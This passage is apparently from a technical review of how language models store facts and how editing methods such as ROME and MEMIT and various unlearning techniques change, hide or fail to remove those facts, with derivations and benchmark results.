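The findings on entity cells and backup routes come from different models, which is part of the reason they conflict less than they seem to. Yona and colleagues found the clearest entity cells in Qwen2.5 7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test. Hochman and colleagues found the backup routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where Yona and colleagues had much weaker evidence for entity cells.

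The studies also measured different things. An entity cell may represent whom the text is about, for later layers to use, while an attribute-computation path produces one fact about that person. A neuron in layer 2 could therefore control access to facts that later layers store. Yona and colleagues favour this view, which resembles the Google DeepMind team's hypothesis that early layers turn a name into a distinctive code and later layers map that code to attributes. The DeepMind team found no neuron with similar effects on most facts about Michael Jordan, but they checked only layers 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B, whereas many of the entity cells in Qwen2.5 are in layers 0 and 1.

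Alternatively, the neuron may store the facts as well as give access to them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation, and Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a single vector can in principle hold all of an entity's attributes. The multi-step paths make this less likely, since a vector that already held every answer shouldn't need several more layers of processing, but those paths come from other models. A simple test would be to apply a probe for each relation directly to the neuron's output vector.

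Models can store facts that they have trouble accessing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions in both directions. For example, the model had to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played their first gig.

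GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Such models encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall without it. The gap in recall may help explain why entity cells are easier to find for popular entities, though Calderon and colleagues studied only answers, not neurons. The results also mean that a model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that a fact has been removed, especially for obscure people.

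Suppressing an entity cell could make the model process a well-known person like an obscure one. The hidden state at "Obama" might no longer contain his birthplace, so a probe there would not find it, even though the weights that supply the birthplace remained intact. An upstream change can therefore hide a fact without removing it, just as a change to the output can, and the upstream change can be harder to detect.

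### If one site goes and training continues

The two accounts predict different outcomes if an engineer permanently deletes the Obama neuron and someone then trains the model on a few facts about him. If the neuron only gives access, training has to rebuild one link, from the name to the code that later layers recognise. Relearning his birthplace should then also bring back his wife's name and his party, even if the new training data don't mention them. A model that had never known these facts would have to learn each separately.

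If the model instead has several routes to each fact, some answers might survive the deletion, because a deeper route may not need the deleted neuron. Others might return after training strengthens an existing route. Recovery should vary more across relations than under the access account, since Hochman and colleagues found that different relations use different sets of layers. For example, his native language might return well before his wife's name. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, and deleting one neuron would then be the easiest kind of removal to undo.

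The closest direct test used small, older models. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT to label names in text, then deleted the half of its neurons most closely associated with place names. The model's overall score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 (1 is perfect) and recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had been strongest in the last layer, but after retraining it was strongest two layers earlier, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts. This shows how easily a model can move a function elsewhere in the network. But the retraining data contained labelled place names, so the recovery doesn't show that any particular fact had survived the deletion.

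Even unrelated training might undo a removal. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used tiny networks whose weights they could read as logical rules. They suppressed one rule with two common unlearning methods, then trained the networks only on the other rules. The suppressed rule returned in 46% of runs with one method and 83% with the other, and the weights moved almost directly back towards their original values. The rule never returned when they trained a new network to imitate the old one without examples of the unwanted rule. Language models are far more complicated, but the result suggests that a small change to an otherwise intact network is fragile.

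Common unlearning methods may not remove even one site. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of facts about celebrities in two 3-billion-parameter models. After unlearning, the neurons that support the facts had changed less than the neurons that suppress them. In effect, unlearning had mainly added new suppression, which later training could weaken, letting the facts return.

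Unlearning can remove data at its source when the weights that store it are known. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models on the personal data of invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and allowed each group's data to change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods mostly failed to target the right weights, and attackers could recover the data. A simple method restricted to the right weights erased the data well and resisted the same attacks.

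This result is encouraging, but the training setup prevented the data from spreading to other weights. Ordinary training has no such restriction, and the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that real facts do spread. To make a model forget a real person, an engineer would have to find the weights that supply each fact and the neuron that gives access to them, then check the deeper layers for another route.

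## Editing one fact about the Eiffel Tower

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single fact by altering one matrix in one MLP layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with an example that edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model suggested a train to Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, and answered "the Vatican" when asked what is right across from the tower.

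The method is now mainly of historical interest. It edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues meant it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. But many later editing methods still change what the MLPs add at the last token of the name. They therefore intervene upstream, and their results show how much such a change can achieve.

### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues located the lookup with a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements it completed correctly and added random noise to the tokens of the name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its normal value. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, around layer 15 of 48, had the largest effect and raised the average probability to 15.0%.

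When they also froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the subject's name into facts about the subject.

### The matrix as a store of keys and values

ROME changes only $W$, the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer. It treats the vector that enters $W$ as a key $k$, which identifies the entity, and the vector that comes out as a value $v$, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

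Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how a matrix can store such pairs. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ returns exactly $v_i$ when multiplied by $k_i$, because every other term is zero. Real keys overlap, so the matrix can only come close. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, ROME assumes that training found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Such a matrix satisfies

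$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should keep this error as small as possible, but it must return the new value $v_*$ for the tower's key $k_*$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to introduce an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) and set the derivative to zero, which gives

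$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation removes $V$, so nobody needs to know the values the model has already stored. With $C = KK^{\top}$, the result is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Requiring $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

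Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the keys that occur in Wikipedia text. Substituting $\Lambda$ back in shows what the edited layer does with any key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $g(k)$ is 1 for the tower's own key and should be near 0 for unrelated names. The formula doesn't depend on the question, so the layer adds the same vector whenever the model processes a name whose key resembles $k_*$.

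### Finding the new value

Meng and colleagues found $v_*$ by optimisation. They replaced the layer's output at the last name token with a vector $z$ and adjusted it until the model completed the prompt $p$, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", with "Rome":

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \left[-\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid p) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)\right]$$

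The second term penalises any difference between the edited and unedited models' predictions for another prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edited model still describes the tower as a tower. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

On CounterFact, the edited GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. To check for side effects, the dataset includes prompts about similar entities whose facts should not change, such as the Louvre. The right answer was more probable than the new one for 78.9% of these prompts, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also taught the new facts, but it lowered that figure to 10.3%.

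### One key for every context

The text before the name can affect the key, so Meng and colleagues put the name after 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and averaged the 50 keys. ROME therefore works well only if the early representation of a name barely depends on context. If "Eiffel Tower" produced a very different key in each context, the average would match none of them, and the edit would rarely take effect.

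Measurements in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) support this. When the same fact appeared as a statement, a question and an instruction, the keys in Qwen2.5 7B had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, compared with about 0.04 between different entities.

But similar keys don't guarantee that an edit will work in context. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced CHED, a test that adds related text before the edited prompt, and found that otherwise successful methods often fail it. *SUIT* (2025) reports average success on CHED of 74.5% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, 91.0% for AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave other knowledge unchanged, and 93.7% for its own newer editor, also called SUIT. MEMIT did worst (70.4%) when the added text mentioned things connected with the old answer.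 That may have little to do with the key, since text about France could favour "Paris" directly.

Facts that depend on a date are a harder case for the assumption. An average over random text doesn't represent a particular date, so editing Cristiano Ronaldo's club would probably affect the model's answer for every year.

ROME's original code did not apply the assumption consistently. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that it used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key without a prefix in others. The denominator $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$ is always positive when the same key is on both sides, but it can come close to zero when the keys differ, which makes the change to $W$ enormous.

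Some single edits wrecked the whole model for this reason. In the worst case for one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, reached about 26,000, compared with 74 for normal edits. It stayed at about 71 when the averaged key was used throughout. So for some names, a random prefix changes the key a lot.

### The new attribute where nobody asked for it

Because the edit acts whenever the model reads the name, the model can wrongly produce "Rome" after text that only mentions the tower. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues call such errors "loud facts" in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and words such as "Vatican" also became more likely.

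CounterFact's check for side effects misses this because its prompts about other entities never mention the edited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore built CounterFact+, which states the edit before each of these prompts. For example, after an edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model reads that her mother tongue is English and must then give Montesquieu's native language. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer from the edit.

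| Model and editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, because the added sentence contains the wrong answer and models tend to repeat words from the prompt. A fair comparison therefore measures the gap between edited and unedited models on the same test. For ROME on GPT-J, that gap grows from 4 percentage points to 30 with the added sentence. The test always adds a whole false statement, not just the name, so a mention of Darrieux alone might do less damage.

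Eager retrieval explains why "English" is available when the question is about Montesquieu, but not why it becomes more probable than the correct answer. An unedited model also retrieves facts about Darrieux, but they rarely determine how it completes the next sentence. The difference is probably due to the optimisation, which rewards $v_*$ for making one answer as probable as possible and never penalises it for raising that answer's probability elsewhere. Attention heads that extract the same attributes whatever the question, like the subject heads in Pythia, would then pass on an unusually strong signal. The fine-tuned models degrade less on this test, but fine-tuning one layer carries over poorly to new wordings. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 47.9% success on reworded prompts for a method of this kind.

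### Linked facts that don't follow

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether edited models get such consequences right in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They used only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before editing. The table shows GPT-2 XL's average accuracy after editing, with the tower as an example.

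| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edit | The tower's country is now Italy | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The edit combined with a fact about the new answer | The mayor of the tower's city | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The edit reached through another entity | The city of Gustave Eiffel's most famous work | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the entity, which should stay the same | The tower's height | 37.6% | 39.1% |

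Edits carried over reliably only to other names for the same entity, where accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. Well-known entities were harder to edit consistently. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular entities.

Eager retrieval is a plausible reason for the failure on logical consequences. When a model reads "Eiffel Tower", it probably retrieves "France" along with "Paris" rather than inferring the country from the city, so changing the city leaves the country as it was. Some consequences do appear, as in the answer about the Vatican, perhaps because a vector optimised to produce "Rome" also carries associations with Rome.

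The formula explains more directly why the edit damages the tower's other facts. At the tower's key, the edit replaces the layer's entire output, $Wk_*$, with $v_*$. That output may also have carried the tower's height and year of construction, and the optimisation preserves only the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a". Cohen and colleagues' error analysis fits this explanation. Of 200 wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after ROME edits, only 20.5% were the old answer, while 45% were something like "unknown" and 34.5% were another wrong answer or unrelated text.

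Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. It can't remove facts from the model, because everything stored in the weights stays there. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to get the same consistency by changing the weights, using logical rules to find the linked facts and edit them too.

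### Several edits to one name

Someone who wants to update everything about a person has to edit several facts under one name, and therefore under nearly one key. A matrix can't return two different values for the same key. MEMIT, which can make thousands of edits at once, shows the problem clearly. If $K_e$ and $V_e$ hold the keys and values of the edits, its update for a layer is

$$\hat{W} = W + (V_e - WK_e)\,K_e^{\top}\,(C + K_eK_e^{\top})^{-1}$$

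For a single edit, this is ROME's formula with 1 added to the denominator, so the output moves towards the new value but need not reach it. If two edits share a key, the output moves towards the average of their values, which may express neither fact well. If the edits come one after the other, the later one tends to overwrite the earlier one.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. Their benchmark has 4,503 entities with an average of 4.9 facts each. ROME, MEMIT and a related method did much worse when all the edits concerned one entity than when each concerned a different one. In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same entity had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often when the second concerned the same entity than when it concerned a different one. Three other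 editing methods hardly showed this effect, but they worked less well overall.

*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) avoids the conflict by looking for one value that expresses all the new facts together. Liu and colleagues found that the edited model completes the original sentences correctly but often fails when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. They added random noise to the new value and measured how much it took to change the model's answers. This limit fell from an average of 92.9 for a single fact to 23.3 for several facts at once. Rewording the prompt shifted the layer's output by 26.1, which exceeds the limit for several facts.

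They attribute part of the shift to $C^{-1}$, which magnifies differences between keys in directions where keys vary little. Their editor, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, which reduced the shift to 17.4. It also optimises the value on several wordings of each fact. On questions and instructions, Qwen2.5 7B gave the edited answer 86.7% of the time with RoSE, 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge, 63.8% with AlphaEdit and 50.5% with MEMIT, compared with 26.0% for the unedited model. RoSE did less well on paraphrases (63.8%), and users must supply all the facts about an entity in one batch.

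### Questions that leave the name out

Edits do worse the more steps a question requires, according to *RIPPLECOT*'s (2024) summary of earlier tests with two to four steps. To say which language people speak in the Eiffel Tower's city, an edited model has to get from the tower to Rome and from Rome to Italian. The word "Rome" isn't in the question, so early layers can't look up facts about Rome at the last token of its name. The model has to look them up later in the prompt, probably in deeper layers. An edit to a fact about Rome that acts only in early layers might not affect that lookup.

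Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, looked for the neurons that handle these hidden steps in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They report that an unnamed intermediate entity activates "query neurons", which in turn activate "value neurons" in later layers that supply the next piece of the answer. Their method edits the layers containing either kind of neuron. Its accuracy on multi-step questions was 9.44% higher than the best earlier method's on GPT-J and 37.46% higher on Qwen3-8B. Leaving the query layers unedited reduced performance by 16.51%, and leaving the value layers unedited reduced it by 40.45%.

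These results limit what eager retrieval can explain, because a model can also identify an entity by reasoning. If an edit removes a fact only from the early lookup at "Eiffel Tower", the model might still recall it when asked about the most famous iron tower in France.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing does not seem to locate it, so its success is not proof that tracing finds where a model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts instead of averages. They measured the tracing effect at each layer for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked. ROME achieved an average of 99% of the possible increase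 in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts by minimising the probability of the right answer, which is closer to unlearning. Tracing was hardly more useful there. Across all their tasks and editing methods, it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, in an artificial task where the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the name, as in causal tracing.

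One explanation is that tracing finds where the hidden states carry a fact during a normal run, while editing finds where a change can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the name matters. But tracing doesn't identify the right layer to edit for a particular fact.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. A strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact, and the backup routes in newer models are consistent with this. Hase and colleagues still find it surprising, because later layers depend on earlier ones for the right input and freely rearranging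 a model's layers badly damages it.

The success of very late edits also suggests overriding. In the newer models that Agarwal tested, replacing the hidden state at a country's name in late layers almost never changed the answer, whereas ROME still works at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J. The models differ, but the most likely reason is that an optimised vector can force an answer through the few remaining layers when an ordinary hidden state can't.

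An override is enough to make the model give a new answer, but not to remove the old one. Any trace of "Paris" before the edited layer remains readable, and all other layers keep their weights, including any that add "Paris". CounterFact would not detect this, since it tests only whether "Rome" is more probable than "Paris".

The edit can also be detected, because the difference between the old and new matrices has rank one, and ordinary training very rarely produces such a change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this property can help identify the edited layer, and how the altered matrix can reveal which relation the edit changed. Someone who downloads the model could therefore learn that an engineer had changed a location, and which layer to inspect.

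## Unlearning at the lookup stage compared with the output stage

Unlearning is supposed to remove a fact, whereas an edit such as ROME's only has to outweigh it. An engineer can try to remove the fact by retraining either the MLPs that look it up when the model processes the subject's name (upstream) or the parts that turn it into an answer (downstream). Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and found that upstream unlearning was much more robust to rewording the question or retraining the model. Later studies support this only in part, and downstream methods also have advantages.

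### One hidden state with several readers

To see why the location matters, suppose the hidden state at the end of "Michael Jordan" is just three numbers, $h = (3, 2, 1)$. The first stands for his sport (positive for basketball, negative for baseball), the second for his team and the third for his birthplace. Each later part of the model reads this state by multiplying the three numbers by its own weights and adding the results.

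An engineer who wants the model to forget which sport Michael Jordan plays could disable the reader that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which acts at the output stage. The engineer could instead intervene at the lookup stage, changing the lookup so that the first number becomes 0.

| Reader | Weights | Before | Reader silenced | Sport removed at lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
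| Multiple-choice question on the sport | (1, 0.5, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Question on the team | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Question on the birthplace | (0.5, 0, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Probe for the sport | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With the first reader silenced, the model can't complete the sentence, but the multiple-choice reader and the probe still find basketball. Retraining can also rebuild the silenced reader from someone else's data. Take a baseball player with the hidden state $(-3, 1, 2)$ and a simple training rule, which adds 0.1 times the right label (−1 for baseball) times the hidden state to the reader's weights. Starting from zero, the reader becomes

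$$0.1 \times (-1) \times (-3, 1, 2) = (0.3, -0.1, -0.2)$$

For Jordan, the reader now gives $0.3 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.5$, which indicates basketball, although the new training data never mentioned him. After the upstream change, the same reader gives −0.4, which indicates the wrong sport.

The upstream change also has problems. The multiple-choice reader still gives 1, because anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often recover an unlearned fact by reasoning from related knowledge like this, so its method also removes supporting facts. In the example, that means removing the team, so the model can no longer use that fact for any other purpose.

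The birthplace signal also falls from 2.5 to 1, because it is read partly from the first number. Upstream removal affects every use of the name, including in match reports and in sentences where the sport helps distinguish Jordan from the actor Michael B. Jordan. The damage depends on how much the stored attributes overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this by applying the same three unlearning algorithms to different models, using the same data. Models with less overlap consistently forgot the target with less harm to other knowledge.

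### How Guo and colleagues chose what to train

Guo and colleagues used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, which can answer the same question in more formats than Pythia 2.8B can. They used two sets of facts: the sports of 1,567 athletes, taken from the Google DeepMind team's study, and CounterFact statements for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

The lookup MLPs for athletes were found by training probes on every layer and choosing the layers where accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so its lookup MLPs were found by working backwards from the output with path patching, which corrupts the connection between two chosen components and leaves the others intact. This first identified the attention heads and MLPs that affect the answer directly,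 and then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through them. The second group became the lookup set.

For comparison, other sets of components were chosen by their effect on the output, using either causal tracing, the method behind ROME, or attribution patching, a faster approximation. Each set had the same number of weights as the lookup set. Attribution patching favoured later layers, while causal tracing also picked some lookup MLPs, especially in Gemma 2 9B. Other comparisons involved training random components, all the MLPs or the whole model.

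The training objective was the same for every set:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{inject}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}$$

The first term rewards a new, false answer to the chosen questions, the second rewards correct answers about the remaining facts, and the third preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. The numbers $\lambda$ set the terms' relative weights. Most of the experiments therefore overwrote facts, for example by training the model to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

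In one experiment, the model had to forget the correct sport without learning a replacement. The first term of the training objective rewarded a high $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. This reward levels off as $p$ approaches zero, so training does little to push $p$ below the value it would have in a model that had never learned the fact.

### Changed questions, retraining and probes

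The table shows the models' accuracy after this last experiment, which targeted every basketball player. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original prompt | Other sports | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
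| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Unlearning guided by attribution patching gave a perfect result on the original prompt, but the model still picked basketball 76.7% of the time in multiple-choice questions. This is consistent with the model keeping the fact while a later stage is blocked from reading it out. However, training the whole model did nearly as well as training the lookup MLPs. The results for the lookup MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model are all close to or below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the four sports offered.

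Training the lookup MLPs had a clearer advantage when the goal was to make the model associate selected athletes with a new sport. Only these edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher than that of the other methods. Training the lookup MLPs also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact.

Guo and colleagues tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the altered athletes and testing them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing regained as much as 63% of the lost information, compared with about 20% after lookup training. Only this task separated the methods. When an entire sport had changed, every model regained 100%, because learning that half of the players play basketball reveals that the others do too. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%.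 Even on the athlete task, lookup training had competitive alternatives in training the whole model, all MLPs or random components.

They also trained probes on the unaltered athletes and applied them to the altered ones. In models edited with output-based methods, the probes found the original sport in early layers for almost 100% of athletes. After lookup training, the probes found the original sport least often, and by the late layers they almost always found the new one.

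The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks. Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers because a probe could read the sport there, so changing those layers was likely to change what a probe reads. If a model had never learned these athletes' sports, a probe would be right about a third of the time by chance, so a score near zero means that a false fact has replaced the true one. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well on this test as training the lookup layers.

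Guo and colleagues attribute their results to the other methods mainly changing extraction. To check this, they learned which weights to set to zero, about 6 million in each case, and counted where these were. Without any restriction on location, this removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. For causal tracing, however, the shares hardly differed: 0.11% of the extraction heads, 0.15% of the extraction MLPs and 0.13% of the lookup MLPs. The results are good evidence against choosing weights by their effect on the output, but much weaker evidence that lookup training beats training everything.

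### Replications and challenges since 2024

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, dispute the broader premise. They concluded from controlled experiments that finding and changing specific weights is not an effective way to remove unwanted knowledge. Their work extends the doubts that Hase and colleagues had raised about editing to unlearning.

The LACUNA experiments of Boglioni and colleagues suggest that the problem may be finding the right weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.515 for targeting the weights that held the personal data, while a method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. AlphaEdit, which changes early-to-middle MLPs, was among the easiest methods to reverse by retraining. But the experiments are not a fair test of lookup training, because the data was in randomly chosen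 weights throughout most of the network, and a method that targets the lookup MLPs would not be expected to find them.

The choice to target only MLPs is also open to challenge. *AI Engram* (2026) tried unlearning with different types of weights in Llama 3.2 1B. Changing only one type of MLP matrix and the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token gets, worked as well as changing all types. Leaving out those three types made unlearning fail almost completely. In a small transformer, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) found that the attention components were essential for resisting relearning. Guo and colleagues had also found attention heads after layer 2 that affect how readable an athlete's sport is, but didn't include them in the lookup set.

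Changing the weights that hold an association may also leave traces. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied MEMIT to a four-layer transformer that had memorised a sentence. The probability of recall fell from 0.978 to 0.00008, but a probe for signs of memorisation still scored a perfect 1.000. Such a probe may reveal only that the model memorised something, not what it memorised.

Other results favour acting before the output. *TULIP* (2026) chooses a separate layer for each input and applies the unlearning loss there instead of at the output. This improved every existing method in the comparison, mostly by preserving other abilities. The paper attributes the gain to not changing the layers that read out the answer. The figures come from a single run. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that targeting particular MLP layers also helps image-processing models selectively forget a person's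 identity.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) offers a reason for the mixed record. Training changes a model, so an earlier account of what its components do can be out of date before training ends. The paper finds that MLP-based circuits tend to stay in place, while attention-based ones move. If so, locating the lookup in advance should work better for facts than for skills.

### When blocking the answer may be enough

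If users see only a model's answers, the provider has good reasons to prefer a change at the output stage. Such a change can be easy to make and undo, and it can withhold a fact in one setting while keeping it available in another. For example, a company might want the model to give an answer to its employees but not to outside consultants. Removing the fact at the lookup stage would withhold it from both groups.

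Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) introduced in-context knowledge unlearning in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*. The information to be withheld, such as "Paris", is placed between two special markers in the prompt. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to reply "forgot" if the enclosed word is the answer to the question, and to answer normally otherwise. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a model should reply "forgot" when the markers enclose "Paris" but "Paris" when they enclose "Japan". Leaving out the markers turns the forgetting off. Training took about ten minutes per model on four or eight data-centre GPUs.

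On new questions about real authors, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly replied "forgot" 85% of the time and correctly answered 80% of the questions it should still answer. On general knowledge, which its training did not cover, it correctly replied "forgot" 92.3% of the time but answered only 42.7% of the questions it should have, so it withheld far too much. Mistral 7B withheld too little, with 46.2% and 74.4% on the same two measures. Llama 2 without this training, given a few examples in the prompt, scored 90% and 25% on the authors, so simple prompting was not an adequate substitute for training.

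Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the model selects its output. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared just before the end of the prompt whether or not the model was supposed to withhold it, and "forgot" appeared only in the last layer at the final token. They conclude that language models "pretend to forget". The markers came before the question, so they could have changed what the model looked up at "Eiffel Tower", but apparently they didn't stop it from retrieving the city.

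Their broader measurements support this less strongly. They counted the layers in which the right answer ranked first under the logit lens. In Llama 2 7B, the average was between 0.03 and 0.34 layers with their preferred form of training, so in most cases the answer never ranked first, and the few positive cases are limited evidence that the information is always there. When they trained only the last layer, the average was 0.00, which they take as a sign of more aggressive forgetting. But training only the last layer can't remove anything from the layers before it, so a low count is poor evidence that the information is gone.

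The method also has a practical weakness, since the prompt must contain the word that the model should not output. A provider would have to hide that part of the prompt and know every sensitive answer in advance.

### Weakening attention to the fact

Two methods from 2026 change the model permanently by weakening attention. They act between the lookup and the output, though one may act earlier than its design suggests.

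Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, divide the scores behind the attention weights by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1:

$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{rc'}/\tau}}$$

Dividing attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ above 1 spreads attention more evenly. If one token has a score of 4 and two others have 0, the first gets 96% of the attention at $\tau = 1$ but 74% at $\tau = 2.3$, a value used in one of the paper's main tests. This smoothing made words that carry facts much less predictable but had less effect on words such as "is" and "the". The method therefore uses a smoothed copy of the model as a teacher and trains the original to match its predictions on the forget set, while a second loss term preserves performance on the retain set.

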